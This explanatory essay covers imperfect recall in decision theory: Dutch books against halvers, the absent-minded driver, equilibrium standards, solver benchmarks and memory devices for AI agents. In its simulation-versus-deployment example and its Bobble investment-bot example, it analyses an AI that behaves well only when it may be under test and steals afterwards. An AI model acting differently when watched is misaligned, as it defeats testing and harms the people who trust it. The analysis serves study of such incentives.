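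Opening your box improves your expected result by $10, whatever the other player does. But you each expect to lose $10 if you both open your boxes, and you each break even if neither of you does. Suppose the other player is your clone and will reason exactly as you do. A causal reasoner still opens the box, because leaving it closed wouldn't cause the clone to do the same.

Before the game, you can also pay $65 for a bet that pays $140 if the boxes are empty. (The post describes the bet as paying if there is money in the box, but its payoff table requires the opposite.) The bet is worth $70, so you buy it. If both of you open your boxes and they are full, you gain $60 from the game and lose $65 on the bet. If they are empty, you lose $80 from the game and gain $75 on the bet. You lose $5 either way, even though your credence of 1/2 that the boxes are full is correct.

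The payoffs match those of a halver who pays $40 at each waking for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, after buying the $65 bet on tails on Sunday. The post concludes that a causal halver's loss comes from a dilemma between her two wakings and doesn't show that she is irrational. A commenter replied that clones are different people, who may not care about each other's losses, while Beauty is betting against herself. The post's author answered that shared interests don't remove the dilemma, because at each waking Beauty can still control only the choice she makes then.

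This reply explains why a causal halver keeps accepting the bet, but an owner who pays for the bets at both wakings still loses money. The owner can't tell from the loss alone whether to change the agent's credence or its decision theory. A causal halver becomes safe against Hitchcock's bets if it switches to thirding, or if it keeps its credence and starts to reason evidentially. If it makes both changes, Briggs's bets guarantee it a loss.

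## Choose one policy for every run and compute it

An agent that refuses every bet can't lose money to a Dutch book, but it doesn't earn anything. Its owner wants the policy with the highest ex ante value, and all runs that can't tell their situations apart have to share that policy. The best policy can be hard to find in a large problem. A run that reconsiders it may also conclude, apparently correctly, that a different policy would be better.

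### The absent-minded driver

The standard example is the *absent-minded driver*, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A man is planning his drive home along a highway. Leaving at the first exit takes him to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. Leaving at the second takes him home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and at each one he can't remember whether he has passed the other, so both are in the same information set.

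An AI agent can face the same decision tree. Its operator might restore it from the same checkpoint before each of two steps in a job, where stopping at the first step ruins the job, stopping at the second completes it, and never stopping leaves a poor but usable result.

A driver who doesn't randomise can't get home. He earns 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he takes the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*². The ex ante value is therefore

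4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Its slope is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, and its value is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit yields 5/4.

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he reaches an exit. Suppose he can't randomise and has planned to continue. At an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Leaving now gives him 0 or 4, an average of 2, while his plan gives him only 1. But if he would leave for this reason, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit and he should continue. Once he plans to continue, though, he has the same reason to leave as before.

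If he can randomise, the circle disappears but the conflict remains. Under the plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips, so thirding gives the first exit a credence of 3/5. Suppose he now chooses *p* again, for this exit and any later one, while holding this credence fixed. From the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. He therefore maximises

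3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. He expects 1.8 if he switches and 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. Yet he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed.

Switching to 1/3 also changes what he should believe. A driver who continues less often is less likely to have passed an exit already, so his credence that he is at the first exit rises to 3/4, and the best *p* becomes 1/2. The next revision gives 5/12, and further revisions approach 4/9. At 4/9 he no longer wants to change, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein call this policy *time consistent*. But it earns only 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the plan he started with.

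The same conflict can arise when the best policy doesn't randomise. In another of their examples, an agent visits one information set up to twice and then moves on to a second. It earns 1 for going left three times, 3 for going left, right, right, and nothing otherwise. Always going left is optimal. But when an agent following this policy is in the first information set, it gives each visit a credence of 1/2. It expects 1.5 from going right from now on, since that earns 3 if this is the second visit, compared with 1 from continuing to go left.

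### What the driver controls at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is that someone who has chosen the best plan should keep to it unless he learns something new or his preferences change. The other is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given what he believes at the time. They called commitment to the ex ante optimum the normative rule, but had no firm view on how to resolve the conflict.

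Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. They agreed that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at an exit, but held that his conclusions are consistent. At an exit, he can determine only what he does there, and he knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit. He can coordinate the two choices only beforehand, so at an exit he should take his behaviour at the other one as given.

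On this view, the calculation that led to 1/3 was a mistake, because it let the driver choose for a later exit as well. Suppose instead that he chooses only for this exit and will continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Leaving gets him 4 only if this is the second exit, so he expects 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he will reach the second, where he expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. He therefore expects 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 from continuing too, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

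This is causal decision theory with thirding. For any *p*, the expected gain from continuing rather than leaving is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). This is zero only when *p* is 2/3, so 2/3 is the only policy that leaves such a driver indifferent. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same approach in their paper and proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test, in any decision tree.

The driver still values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 once he reaches an exit. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would accept 4/3 to call off the trip beforehand but refuse it on the road. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann and his co-authors, treats a similar change as a separate matter from the driver's choice. In its example, a $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the trip ends beyond both exits, which has a probability of 1/4, so one ticket bought at the start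 is worth only $25. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every exit loses $30 with probability 1/2, loses $60 with probability 1/4 and gains $140 with probability 1/4. He gains $5 on average, because the expected gain from the ticket at the second exit is larger than the expected loss from the one at the first. As with the bets in the two-cluster example, the number of tickets depends on how the trip turns out.

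### Can the driver choose for later exits?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered that the assumptions behind this reply are plausible but not compelling. Their critics had found it mysterious that a driver could control what he does at an exit where he isn't, but Piccione and Rubinstein found it just as mysterious that he should treat his present choice as having no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances later. An evidential decision theorist would make the same objection.

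They also proposed a test in which a computer program works out the rational policy and runs at each exit. Before the driver acts, he types Y to carry out the program's answer, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from now on. The question is whether a rational driver would always type Y, as one would expect. If the program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement's is 1/3, he expects 1.6 from Y and 1.8 from N, assuming he typed Y at any earlier exit. He would always type Y only if the program's answer were 4/9. (The paper gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but that is the probability of leaving.) Piccione and Rubinstein added that it is easy to find other tests that this policy fails.

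The test is less damaging to the original plan than it looks, because typing N is an action that the driver didn't have before. It lets him settle at the first exit what he will do at the second. If he types N with probability *n* at each exit where the program asks him, the ex ante value is

4/3 + *n*/3 − 2*n*²/3.

This reaches its maximum of 1.375 at *n* = 1/4, slightly more than the original 4/3, and falls to 1 if he always types N. So the driver is right that the replacement has some value, but if he had known about it in the bar, his plan would have included it. A designer whose agent can rewrite the instructions of later runs should put that action in the tree before looking for the best policy.

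Other commentators reached the original plan by different routes. Milano and Perea have the driver consider, before he decides, how absent-minded he is and whether he might be so at only one of the exits. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If they behave alike, both continue with probability 2/3. A pattern in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues is also stable, and it is worth 2 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that the original driver can't achieve this. Software can if the operator labels the two runs "red" and "blue" at random. Under the policy "red stops, blue continues", the job earns 4 when blue comes first and 0 when red does.

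In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that the paradox depends on thirding and that halvers don't face it. This is true of a double halver who reasons evidentially and assumes he will make the same choice at both exits. He is certain to reach an exit, so reaching one gives him no information about how the trip will end, and he values each *p* at 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar.

But halving alone doesn't keep the driver to the plan. A halver who follows the plan has a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit. If he reasons causally, he expects 4/3 from leaving and 5/3 from continuing, so he abandons the plan. The table shows the policy that each kind of driver would not want to change once he follows it.

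| Credence rule and what the driver chooses | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding, this exit only (causal) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Double halving, both exits (evidential) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Double halving, this exit only (causal) | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirding, both exits (evidential) | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Double halving, this exit and later ones | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Thirding, this exit and later ones | 0.44 | 1.19 |

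The two combinations that keep to the best plan are also the two that set the right price for a ticket on cluster A. The last two rows describe a driver who can change what he will do later but treats his credence about where he is as fixed.

### Three standards for a policy

These results suggest three standards by which to judge a policy in any decision tree.

- An *ex ante optimum* is a policy with the highest possible value before the first run starts.
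- An *evidential equilibrium* is a policy that an evidential double halver has no reason to change at any information set it reaches. It considers new action probabilities for every visit to that information set and keeps the rest of the policy fixed.
- A *causal equilibrium* is a policy that a causal thirder has no reason to change at any information set it reaches. It considers a different action on this visit only and keeps its behaviour on all other visits fixed.

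Every ex ante optimum is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues credit this ordering to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who study in a working paper when the choices an agent makes partway through such a problem agree with the best plan. Jessica Taylor had already shown that in environments where an agent has no memory, the best policy is always one that a causal thirder could follow.

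The first implication holds because an evidential double halver values a change almost exactly as a planner would. It adds up the payoffs of all paths through the current information set, each weighted by its probability, and divides by the chance of reaching the set. The agent has to reach the set before it can act there, so its action can't affect that chance or any path that misses the set. A change therefore looks better to the agent exactly when it raises the ex ante value. If no change to the policy raises that value, the agent won't prefer a different action at any single information set.

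To see why the second implication holds, suppose an agent makes some action more likely by a small amount *ε* on every visit to an information set. The chance that this changes its action on one visit is roughly proportional to *ε*. The chance that it changes its actions on two visits on the same path is proportional to *ε*², which is far smaller. Almost all the effect therefore comes from single changes, which are the ones a causal reasoner considers. If a single change is worth making, a small enough shift on every visit is too, so the policy was not an evidential equilibrium.

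The slope of the ex ante value in the direction of an action exactly equals the information set's visit frequency multiplied by the expected value that a causal thirder assigns to the action. For the driver, the visit frequency is 1 + *p* and the advantage of continuing is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). Their product is 4 − 6*p*, the slope of the ex ante value 4*p* − 3*p*².

Neither implication holds in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses left, centre or right at one information set, which it may visit twice, and X or Y at another. It earns 5 if it goes left, then right, then chooses X. It earns 1 if it goes right immediately and then chooses Y. All other paths earn nothing. If it goes left with probability *l*, right with probability *r*, and chooses X with probability *x*, the ex ante value is

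5*lrx* + *r*(1 − *x*).

| Policy | Value | Causal equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium | Ex ante optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Centre, with X planned at the second set | 0 | Yes | No | No |

The second policy, which is to go right and choose Y, is stuck because changing either choice alone lowers the value. To do better, the agent would have to change its behaviour at both information sets.

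If an agent following the third policy goes left once, it returns to the same information set and chooses centre. If it goes right once, it reaches X, which pays nothing without an earlier left turn. A causal reasoner therefore sees no gain in deviating. An evidential reasoner considers going left or right with equal probability on every visit, which would earn 5/4. It must consider mixtures to find this option, because always going left and always going right both earn nothing.

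The three standards often coincide. If an agent has only one information set, an evidential equilibrium is an ex ante optimum, because the policy has no other part to change. When an agent decides whether to buy tickets in the two-cluster example, the payoffs add up, so the ex ante value is linear in the probability of buying and all three standards give the same answer. They can give different answers when the value of one run's action depends on what the other runs do.

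The agent that can't tell simulation from deployment is an example. Its best policy is to act well about 55% of the time, for a value of 2.43. But always acting badly, for a value of 2, is a causal equilibrium. An agent that always acts badly expects 2 from acting badly now and only 1.8 from acting well once, because even if it passes one simulation, it will usually fail the next.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

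In these examples, as in every finite decision tree, the ex ante value is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, because the chance of following each path is a product of probabilities. If a path visits an information set three times, the same probability can appear cubed in that product.

One can also turn any polynomial into a decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. A chance node picks one of the two terms with equal probability. The agent then faces one decision for each factor in the term, and all decisions for the same variable belong to one information set. The agent earns twice the term's coefficient (4 or −6) if it goes left every time, and nothing otherwise. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial under the same limits.

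That problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found such a method. But Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that the best policy for an agent with perfect recall can be found in time that grows only as a power of the tree's size.

Absentmindedness makes the problem hard even in trees three moves deep with a single information set. The 2023 paper proves that ordinary forgetfulness also makes it hard in trees without absentmindedness, by relating them to teams whose members have different information and have to choose a joint plan. Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't remove the difficulty in general, because it is also hard to tell whether some policy achieves a given value or every policy falls short of it by some fixed margin.

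These results concern the worst cases, and many practical problems are much easier. If an agent has one information set and two possible actions, its policy is a single number, the probability of taking the first action, however many runs there are. The owner can plot the policy's value as that probability goes from 0 to 1 and pick the highest point. The search becomes difficult when there are many actions or many information sets.

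Finding a causal equilibrium is easier. One can get close in a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the largest tolerated gain from deviating. But Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that at very high precision, the search is as hard as any problem in the class CLS (*continuous local search*), which experts believe contains hard problems. They also proved that the search belongs to CLS for trees, including the driver's, in which a minimum for every nonzero visit frequency is easy to calculate. Finding a causal equilibrium with at least a given ex ante value is again NP-hard.

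Less is known about evidential equilibria. In trees without absentmindedness, they are the same as causal equilibria. With a single information set, they are the same as ex ante optima and just as hard to find. The paper reports no known exact complexity classification for the remaining cases.

### What gradient methods find

A gradient method starts with some policy, calculates the slope of the ex ante value with respect to each probability, shifts the probabilities a little in the direction of increase, and repeats. If a step would produce an invalid policy, such as one with a negative probability, the method moves to the nearest valid policy instead. It can calculate all the slopes in one pass down the tree and one back up.

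The method stops where no small valid shift has a positive slope. Such a policy is a *KKT point*, named after William Karush, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. Each slope is a visit frequency multiplied by a causal thirder's expected value, so the KKT points are exactly the causal equilibria, as Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023. A gradient method therefore guarantees only causal equilibrium, the weakest of the three standards, whether or not its user has considered causal decision theory or self-locating belief.

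Some causal equilibria are unlikely to cause trouble in practice. In the three-action example, the policy of always choosing centre is a flat point, but shifting a little probability to both left and right increases the value. A search that starts at random will almost never land exactly on that policy.

A local peak is worse, because every search that starts nearby ends there. In the left-or-right example, where two runs earn 1 if both go left and 3 if both go right, the value of going right with probability *q* is 3*q*² + (1 − *q*)². The slope is negative when *q* is below 1/4, so a search that starts there ends with both runs going left, even though they would earn three times as much by both going right.

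### The 2026 benchmark

Until recently, researchers mostly analysed small examples of this kind by hand. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for decision problems with imperfect recall. It contains 61 problems, whose trees have between 86 and about 23 million nodes.

Twenty of the problems extend the simulation example to several test scenarios and more rounds of deployment. In another 23, the agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable candidates it finds but has to forget the unsuitable ones for privacy, so it may pick the same unsuitable person again. The paper compares this to playing Battleship while forgetting every miss. The other 18 are randomly generated trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

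The paper compares eight algorithms. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the ex ante optimum and, if it finishes, proves that its solution is optimal. The other seven search for a causal equilibrium. Three of these are gradient methods: ordinary projected gradient descent, an "optimistic" variant, and AMSGrad, which adjusts its step sizes using past gradients.

The remaining four belong to the *regret matching* family, which researchers have used to build strong poker programs. At each information set, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero, and both versions have a "predictive" form that uses the last slopes as its prediction of the next ones. None of the four requires the user to choose a step size.

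The authors ran each of these seven methods from 12 random starting policies per problem and reported the median result. They generally allowed four hours and at most 6,000 steps. In the table, "converged" means that Gurobi proved its policy optimal or that another method reached a causal equilibrium within a very small tolerance. "Best value" is the share of problems on which no other method reached a higher value.

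| Algorithm | Converged | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

Gurobi failed to finish on most problems with more than about 20,000 nodes, although it finished some simulation problems with up to about 100,000. The authors conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms ordinary gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude in speed. The results support this, but the comparison with AMSGrad is closer. AMSGrad converged on all but one problem and was often the fastest method on large search problems. However, the authors tried 27 settings for AMSGrad on each problem and reported the best, whereas regret matching needs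 no tuning.

Fast convergence didn't always lead to a good policy. On a search problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes to a policy worth 15.87. Regret matching took more than two hours but found one worth 16.36. Both policies meet the causal standard within the tolerance, so a designer who checked only for convergence would have had no reason to reject the worse one.

On the simulation problems, all seven methods reached the same value every time, and where Gurobi finished, it confirmed this value was optimal. The random trees were harder. On three of them, Gurobi ran out of time, but the best policy it had found was still better than the median result of every other method.

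| Random tree | Gurobi's best so far | Range of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 nodes | 0.72 | 0.66–0.68 |
| 35,000 nodes | 1.00 | 0.92–0.95 |
| 42,000 nodes | 0.69 | 0.55–0.65 |

Nobody knows the optimum for most of the larger trees, so it is only weak evidence that several methods have found it when they agree. The benchmark also requires a complete list of the tree's nodes. Problems too large to list this way would need reinforcement learning and are left to future work.

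### Searches that end in a poor policy

The losses on the random trees are modest, but the paper's appendix constructs cases in which they can be as large as one likes. In one family of problems, the value of acting with probability *x* is (*x*ᵏ − *ε*)²/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, this equals

10*x*²⁰ − 2*x*¹⁰ + 0.1.

One can read this as a reward of 10 if all twenty runs act, a penalty of 2 if the first ten all act, and a fixed payment of 0.1. If every run acts, the value is 8.1. But when *x* is below about 0.79, making the runs slightly more likely to act lowers the value, because the penalty grows faster than the reward. Gradient methods and regret matching that start below this point therefore end at *x* = 0, where the value is 0.1. A uniformly random starting point falls below it 79% of the time.

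The two families of algorithms give different results in two other examples. In the first, there is a local peak at *x* = 1/2 with only a ninth of the value at 0 or 1. Gradient methods that start near the middle stay there, while regret matching takes such a large first step that it almost always reaches the optimum. In the second, the value is 16*x*²(1 − *x*)², so the runs earn something only if some act and others don't, and the optimum is at *x* = 1/2. Regret matching jumps past it to 0 or 1, where the value is zero, and stays there because no single run can gain by deviating when all the others do the same thing. Gradient methods find the optimum if they start close enough to it.

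It is sensible to start both kinds of algorithm from several points and keep the policy with the highest ex ante value, which is easy to calculate for a given policy. But the number of starts needed can grow quickly with the number of runs. Twelve random starts all fail about 6% of the time in the example with twenty runs, and about 58% of the time with a hundred runs (*k* = 50). A designer who knows that the runs have to act together can avoid this by starting one search from the policy in which they all do.

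## Decide what each run remembers

If the absent-minded driver can't tell the two exits apart, he can expect to earn at most 4/3 under any policy. One bit of memory raises this to 4. The bit starts at 0, and he sets it to 1 when he passes an exit. This splits his single information set into two, so he can continue when the bit is 0 and leave when it is 1, which takes him home every time.

Sometimes a run needs only a label rather than a memory. Suppose an operator starts two copies of an agent at once. One must do task X and the other task Y, and they can't communicate. Without labels, both follow the same policy, so each independently picks X with the same probability *q*. They succeed with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. If the operator labels the copies 1 and 2, the policy "1 takes X, 2 takes Y" always succeeds, although neither copy knows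 what the other has done.

Labels matter more as the number of copies grows. Three unlabelled copies that choose at random among three tasks cover all of them 22% of the time. Ten unlabelled copies that choose at random among ten tasks cover all of them about once in 2,800 attempts.

### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an agent would gain by remembering everything. It defines the *value of recall* as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. If the agent follows the best policy in both cases, this ratio is 3 for the driver (4 divided by 4/3) and 2 for the two unlabelled copies.

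To find the payoff with perfect recall, one splits each information set just enough for the agent to remember what it once knew and did, without learning anything else. For example, suppose every run in the two-cluster example can buy a ticket on cluster A for 20 cents, and the operator settles every ticket. Without recall, the best policy is to buy, which earns 0.8 × $0.80 − 2 × $0.20, or 24 cents per job. With perfect recall, any run after the first knows it must be on B and refuses. The first run still doesn't know its cluster and buys, so the owner earns 0.8 × $0.80 − 0.2 × $0.20, or 60 cents. Recall is therefore worth 36 cents per job. The owner would earn another 4 cents if the first run also knew its cluster, but recall can't supply that information because the first run never had it.

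The ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to each of the driver's payoffs lowers his value of recall from 3 to about 1.24, although remembering still earns him 8/3 more. An owner deciding whether to pay for a log should look at the difference in payoffs instead.

Berker and colleagues prove that a lone agent with an optimal policy gains from recall only if the tree contains absentmindedness or chance nodes. Without either, the agent can plan one path to the best end point. It never meets the same information set twice on that path, so its policy can specify the right action at each one.

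Absentmindedness limits how reliably an agent can follow a path. Suppose that at each information set, the agent chooses each action with the frequency the path requires. The driver's path home requires him to continue once and leave once, so he chooses each with probability 1/2 and gets home with probability 1/4. The paper calls the resulting probability of completing a path its *absentmindedness coefficient*, α. In a tree without chance nodes, the value of recall is at most 1/α, where α is the coefficient of the path to the best end point. This limit is 4 for both the driver and the two copies. The actual value of recall is 3 for the driver and 2 for the copies, because the copies succeed whichever of them takes X.

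The value of recall reaches this limit in the paper's example of Lenny, who must go left in the first half of a series of rounds and right in the second half. His memory resets after every round, so he can do no better than choose at random. With ten rounds, he succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

One bit helps Lenny much less than it helps the driver. He can go left while the bit is 0, set it to 1 with probability 1/5 after each left turn, and go right from then on. He succeeds if he sets the bit right after the fifth turn, which happens with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%. A counter from 0 to 9 takes four bits and makes success certain.

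Chance nodes matter because an agent may see a random result and then forget it. In another of the paper's examples, Dory sees which of *n* equally likely results has occurred and has to match it twice, but forgets it after the first time. She succeeds with probability 1/*n*, but would succeed with probability 1 if she remembered. Let β be the largest number of end points that a plan without randomising can lead to. In a tree without absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most β. This is because an agent with perfect recall spreads its expected payoff over at most β end points, so the best end point contributes at least 1/β of the total, and a forgetful agent can always aim for that end point.

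If a tree has both features, the value of recall is at most the largest β divided by the smallest α. Berker and colleagues also prove that calculating the exact value is NP-hard. Deciding which information sets to split is similarly hard when the number of splits is limited. If the trees are small, a designer with only a few options, such as a counter or a label, can draw the tree for each option and compare the best policies.

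### When more recall makes things worse

A lone agent can always ignore what it remembers, so recall never lowers the value of its best policy. But it can lower the value of the policy a search finds. Berker and colleagues give a tree in which the only causal equilibrium without recall is the best policy, worth 1. Adding recall creates a second equilibrium worth almost nothing. In this equilibrium, the agent avoids a good branch because it plans to act badly there, and it has no reason to correct the plan because it never goes there. A designer can guard against this by starting the new search from the old policy and keeping the result only if its value is higher.

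When other players are involved, recall can hurt everyone, even if they all act optimally. In the paper's main example, Alice decides whether to use an investment bot called Bobble, which starts with a free trial. If Bobble misbehaves in the trial, the game ends. Otherwise it gains access to her money and can invest it or steal it.

Suppose Bobble earns 6 for investing honestly, 10 for running off and nothing if it fails the trial. If it can't remember whether the trial is over and behaves well with probability *c*, it expects

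*c* × (6*c* + 10(1 − *c*)).

This is highest at *c* = 1, so Bobble always behaves well, and Alice can trust it. If Bobble remembers the trial, it will behave well there and steal afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both are worse off. Berker and colleagues prove that in games like this, recall can make both players lose almost everything they would otherwise earn.

Forgetting doesn't always make Bobble honest. If honest investing earned only 4, Bobble would do best to behave well with probability 5/6. Alice must also have good reason to believe that Bobble forgets, which she can't check just by talking to it.

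### Counters, clocks and labels

Several devices can give a run some of the benefits of recall without a complete record of the past.

| Device | What it provides | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run counter | The number of earlier runs | Storage outside the checkpoint | Count doesn't match what happened |
| Clock | The run's place in a known schedule | Makes deliberate forgetting harder | Delays, or copies that start together |
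| Instance label | Which copy this is | A system for assigning unique labels | Two copies with the same label |
| Private random number | A way to act differently from other runs | Less predictable behaviour | Random seed in the checkpoint |
| Shared log | What other runs did | Storage, reading time and privacy | Missing or outdated entries |
| Summary | The main points of earlier runs | Loss of detail | False claims that look like facts |

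A run counter is as good as full recall for pricing tickets in the two-cluster example, but it has to be stored outside the checkpoint. If the operator saves it inside the checkpoint, every restore resets it, and each of the ten runs on B concludes that it is the first. Each will then pay up to 80 cents for a ticket on A, though the fair price is 29 cents.

In *Redundancy-as-Masking* (2025), a small study of language models, the model advanced an experiment number from 1 to 20 over 20 sessions without a mistake. However, all the sessions took place on one continuous page with the earlier conversation still available, so this is weak evidence about restarts from a checkpoint, where that conversation is gone.

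A counter can also be wrong if a run crashes between updating it and acting. Suppose the driver sets his bit just before passing the first exit, then crashes. The restarted run finds the bit at 1, takes the first exit and earns 0. If he passes the exit first and crashes before setting the bit, the next run finds the bit still at 0, continues past the second exit and earns 1. With a 5% chance of a crash between the two steps, he earns an average of 3.80 if he sets the bit first and 3.85 if he passes the exit first. The better order depends on the task. An agent that pays an invoice before recording the payment may pay twice after a crash, but if it records the payment first, it may never pay.

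Successive runs that know the schedule can use a clock to work out which run they are, but parallel copies all read the same time. A clock can also undermine forgetting that the designer intended.

Instance labels distinguish parallel copies as long as each label is unique. If an operator labels an agent, saves a checkpoint and starts two copies from it, both copies have the same label and take the same task. If two copies have the same label with probability *d*, they succeed with probability 1 − *d*. Labels are therefore better than choosing at random when *d* is less than 1/2.

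### Random numbers, private and shared

Two unlabelled copies that each use a private random number to pick between two tasks will choose different ones half the time, even though neither learns anything about the other. If the checkpoint contains the random seed, they always choose the same task and fail. Copies can turn random numbers into labels if they have somewhere to compare them. For example, each could write a number between 1 and 1,000 in a shared file, and the copy with the lower number could take X. They would draw the same number once in 1,000 attempts on average, and could then draw again.

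When runs have to make the same choice, a shared random number is more useful. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 paper with a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. She can make a proper shot only if the two choices match, and she wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way. If she tosses a separate coin for each choice, the choices differ half the time. If she always picks left, the goalkeeper can always dive that way. A single coin toss that she can see both times solves both problems, though it is a form of memory.

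A designer shouldn't assume that language-model runs will agree just because they have the same memory system and no deliberate randomness. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six runs of the same 1,540-question test at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model pick its most likely next word. The number of correct answers varied from 1,199 to 1,212. The paper attributes this to the service hosting the model, long prompts, and borderline decisions by the automatic grader. The totals don't show how many individual answers changed, which could be many more than 13.

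### Logs and summaries

A shared log can remove uncertainty about what earlier runs did, and a summary does the same with less to read. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, developers first gave language-model agents memory mainly to keep them consistent over long tasks. Without memory, an agent may lose track of the state of its work or drift from its goal.

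Current agents differ widely in what they keep. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found five that keep no memory between tasks, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Cline and Gemini CLI keep rules they have learned, while Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions and combines them. OpenCode saves the whole session, including every message and tool output, so a user can pause the agent and resume it later with its full context.

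*RPMem* (2026) tested a memory that a model learns over many sessions. For each of five underlying models, the learned memory was between 6 and 20 percentage points more accurate than the better of two alternatives, giving the model no history or giving it the full history. The developers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that a compact memory can be more useful than a complete transcript.

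However, an agent that writes its own summaries can make its memory worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of storing experience from earlier tasks. Agents that kept the raw records reached 76.6% accuracy, those that added new lessons without changing old ones reached 50.0%, and those that kept rewriting their lessons reached 43.2%. The paper found that models grouped unrelated experiences together and drew lessons that were too general, and that each rewrite built on earlier mistakes. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026) describes a similar result from StreamBench, an older benchmark, where an agent's past experience helped it when correct and hurt it when incorrect.

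Summaries can also record suggestions as facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. In these memories, 86% to 100% of the stored proposals the user had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information. Seeing a proposal described as confirmed in such a memory therefore tells a later run almost nothing about whether the user agreed.

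The driver's bit gives a sense of how much error a record can contain before it does harm. Suppose the bit is wrong with probability *e* at each exit, and he always trusts it. The value of the trip is then

(1 − *e*)(4 − 3*e*).

This is 3.33 when the bit is wrong 10% of the time, and it falls below 4/3 only when the error rate exceeds about 48%. A policy that accounts for the error rate never does worse than 4/3, because the agent can always ignore the bit. The danger is greatest when the agent treats an unreliable record as certain.

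An agent may store a correct record and still not use it when making a decision. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) points out that a system can store the right current state and still give the model an outdated entry. It proposes separate checks for writing to memory and reading from it. A model may also fail to use the right entry after receiving it. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent can recall a user's pollen allergy when asked, but ignores it when planning a spring outing. A designer therefore needs to test what the agent does with its records as well as what it can recall.

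### Forgetting to protect privacy

Besides its proposed use in testing AI systems, forgetting can make an agent more useful, because people will tell it more.

In the blood-donor example from the 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, the system needs to know candidates' HIV status and medical history, but they may refuse to share this unless it deletes what it learns about anyone unsuitable. The system also has to forget that it asked the unsuitable candidates. Otherwise, someone could compare the people it had asked with its list of suitable donors and work out who was unsuitable.

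Deleting the memory of each attempt makes the search slower. Suppose one of ten candidates is suitable, and the system has no idea which. If it remembers whom it has asked, it needs 5.5 attempts on average. If it forgets and picks at random each time, it needs 10. The extra attempts may be worthwhile if many candidates would refuse to take part without the deletion.

### Inspecting an invention and forgetting it

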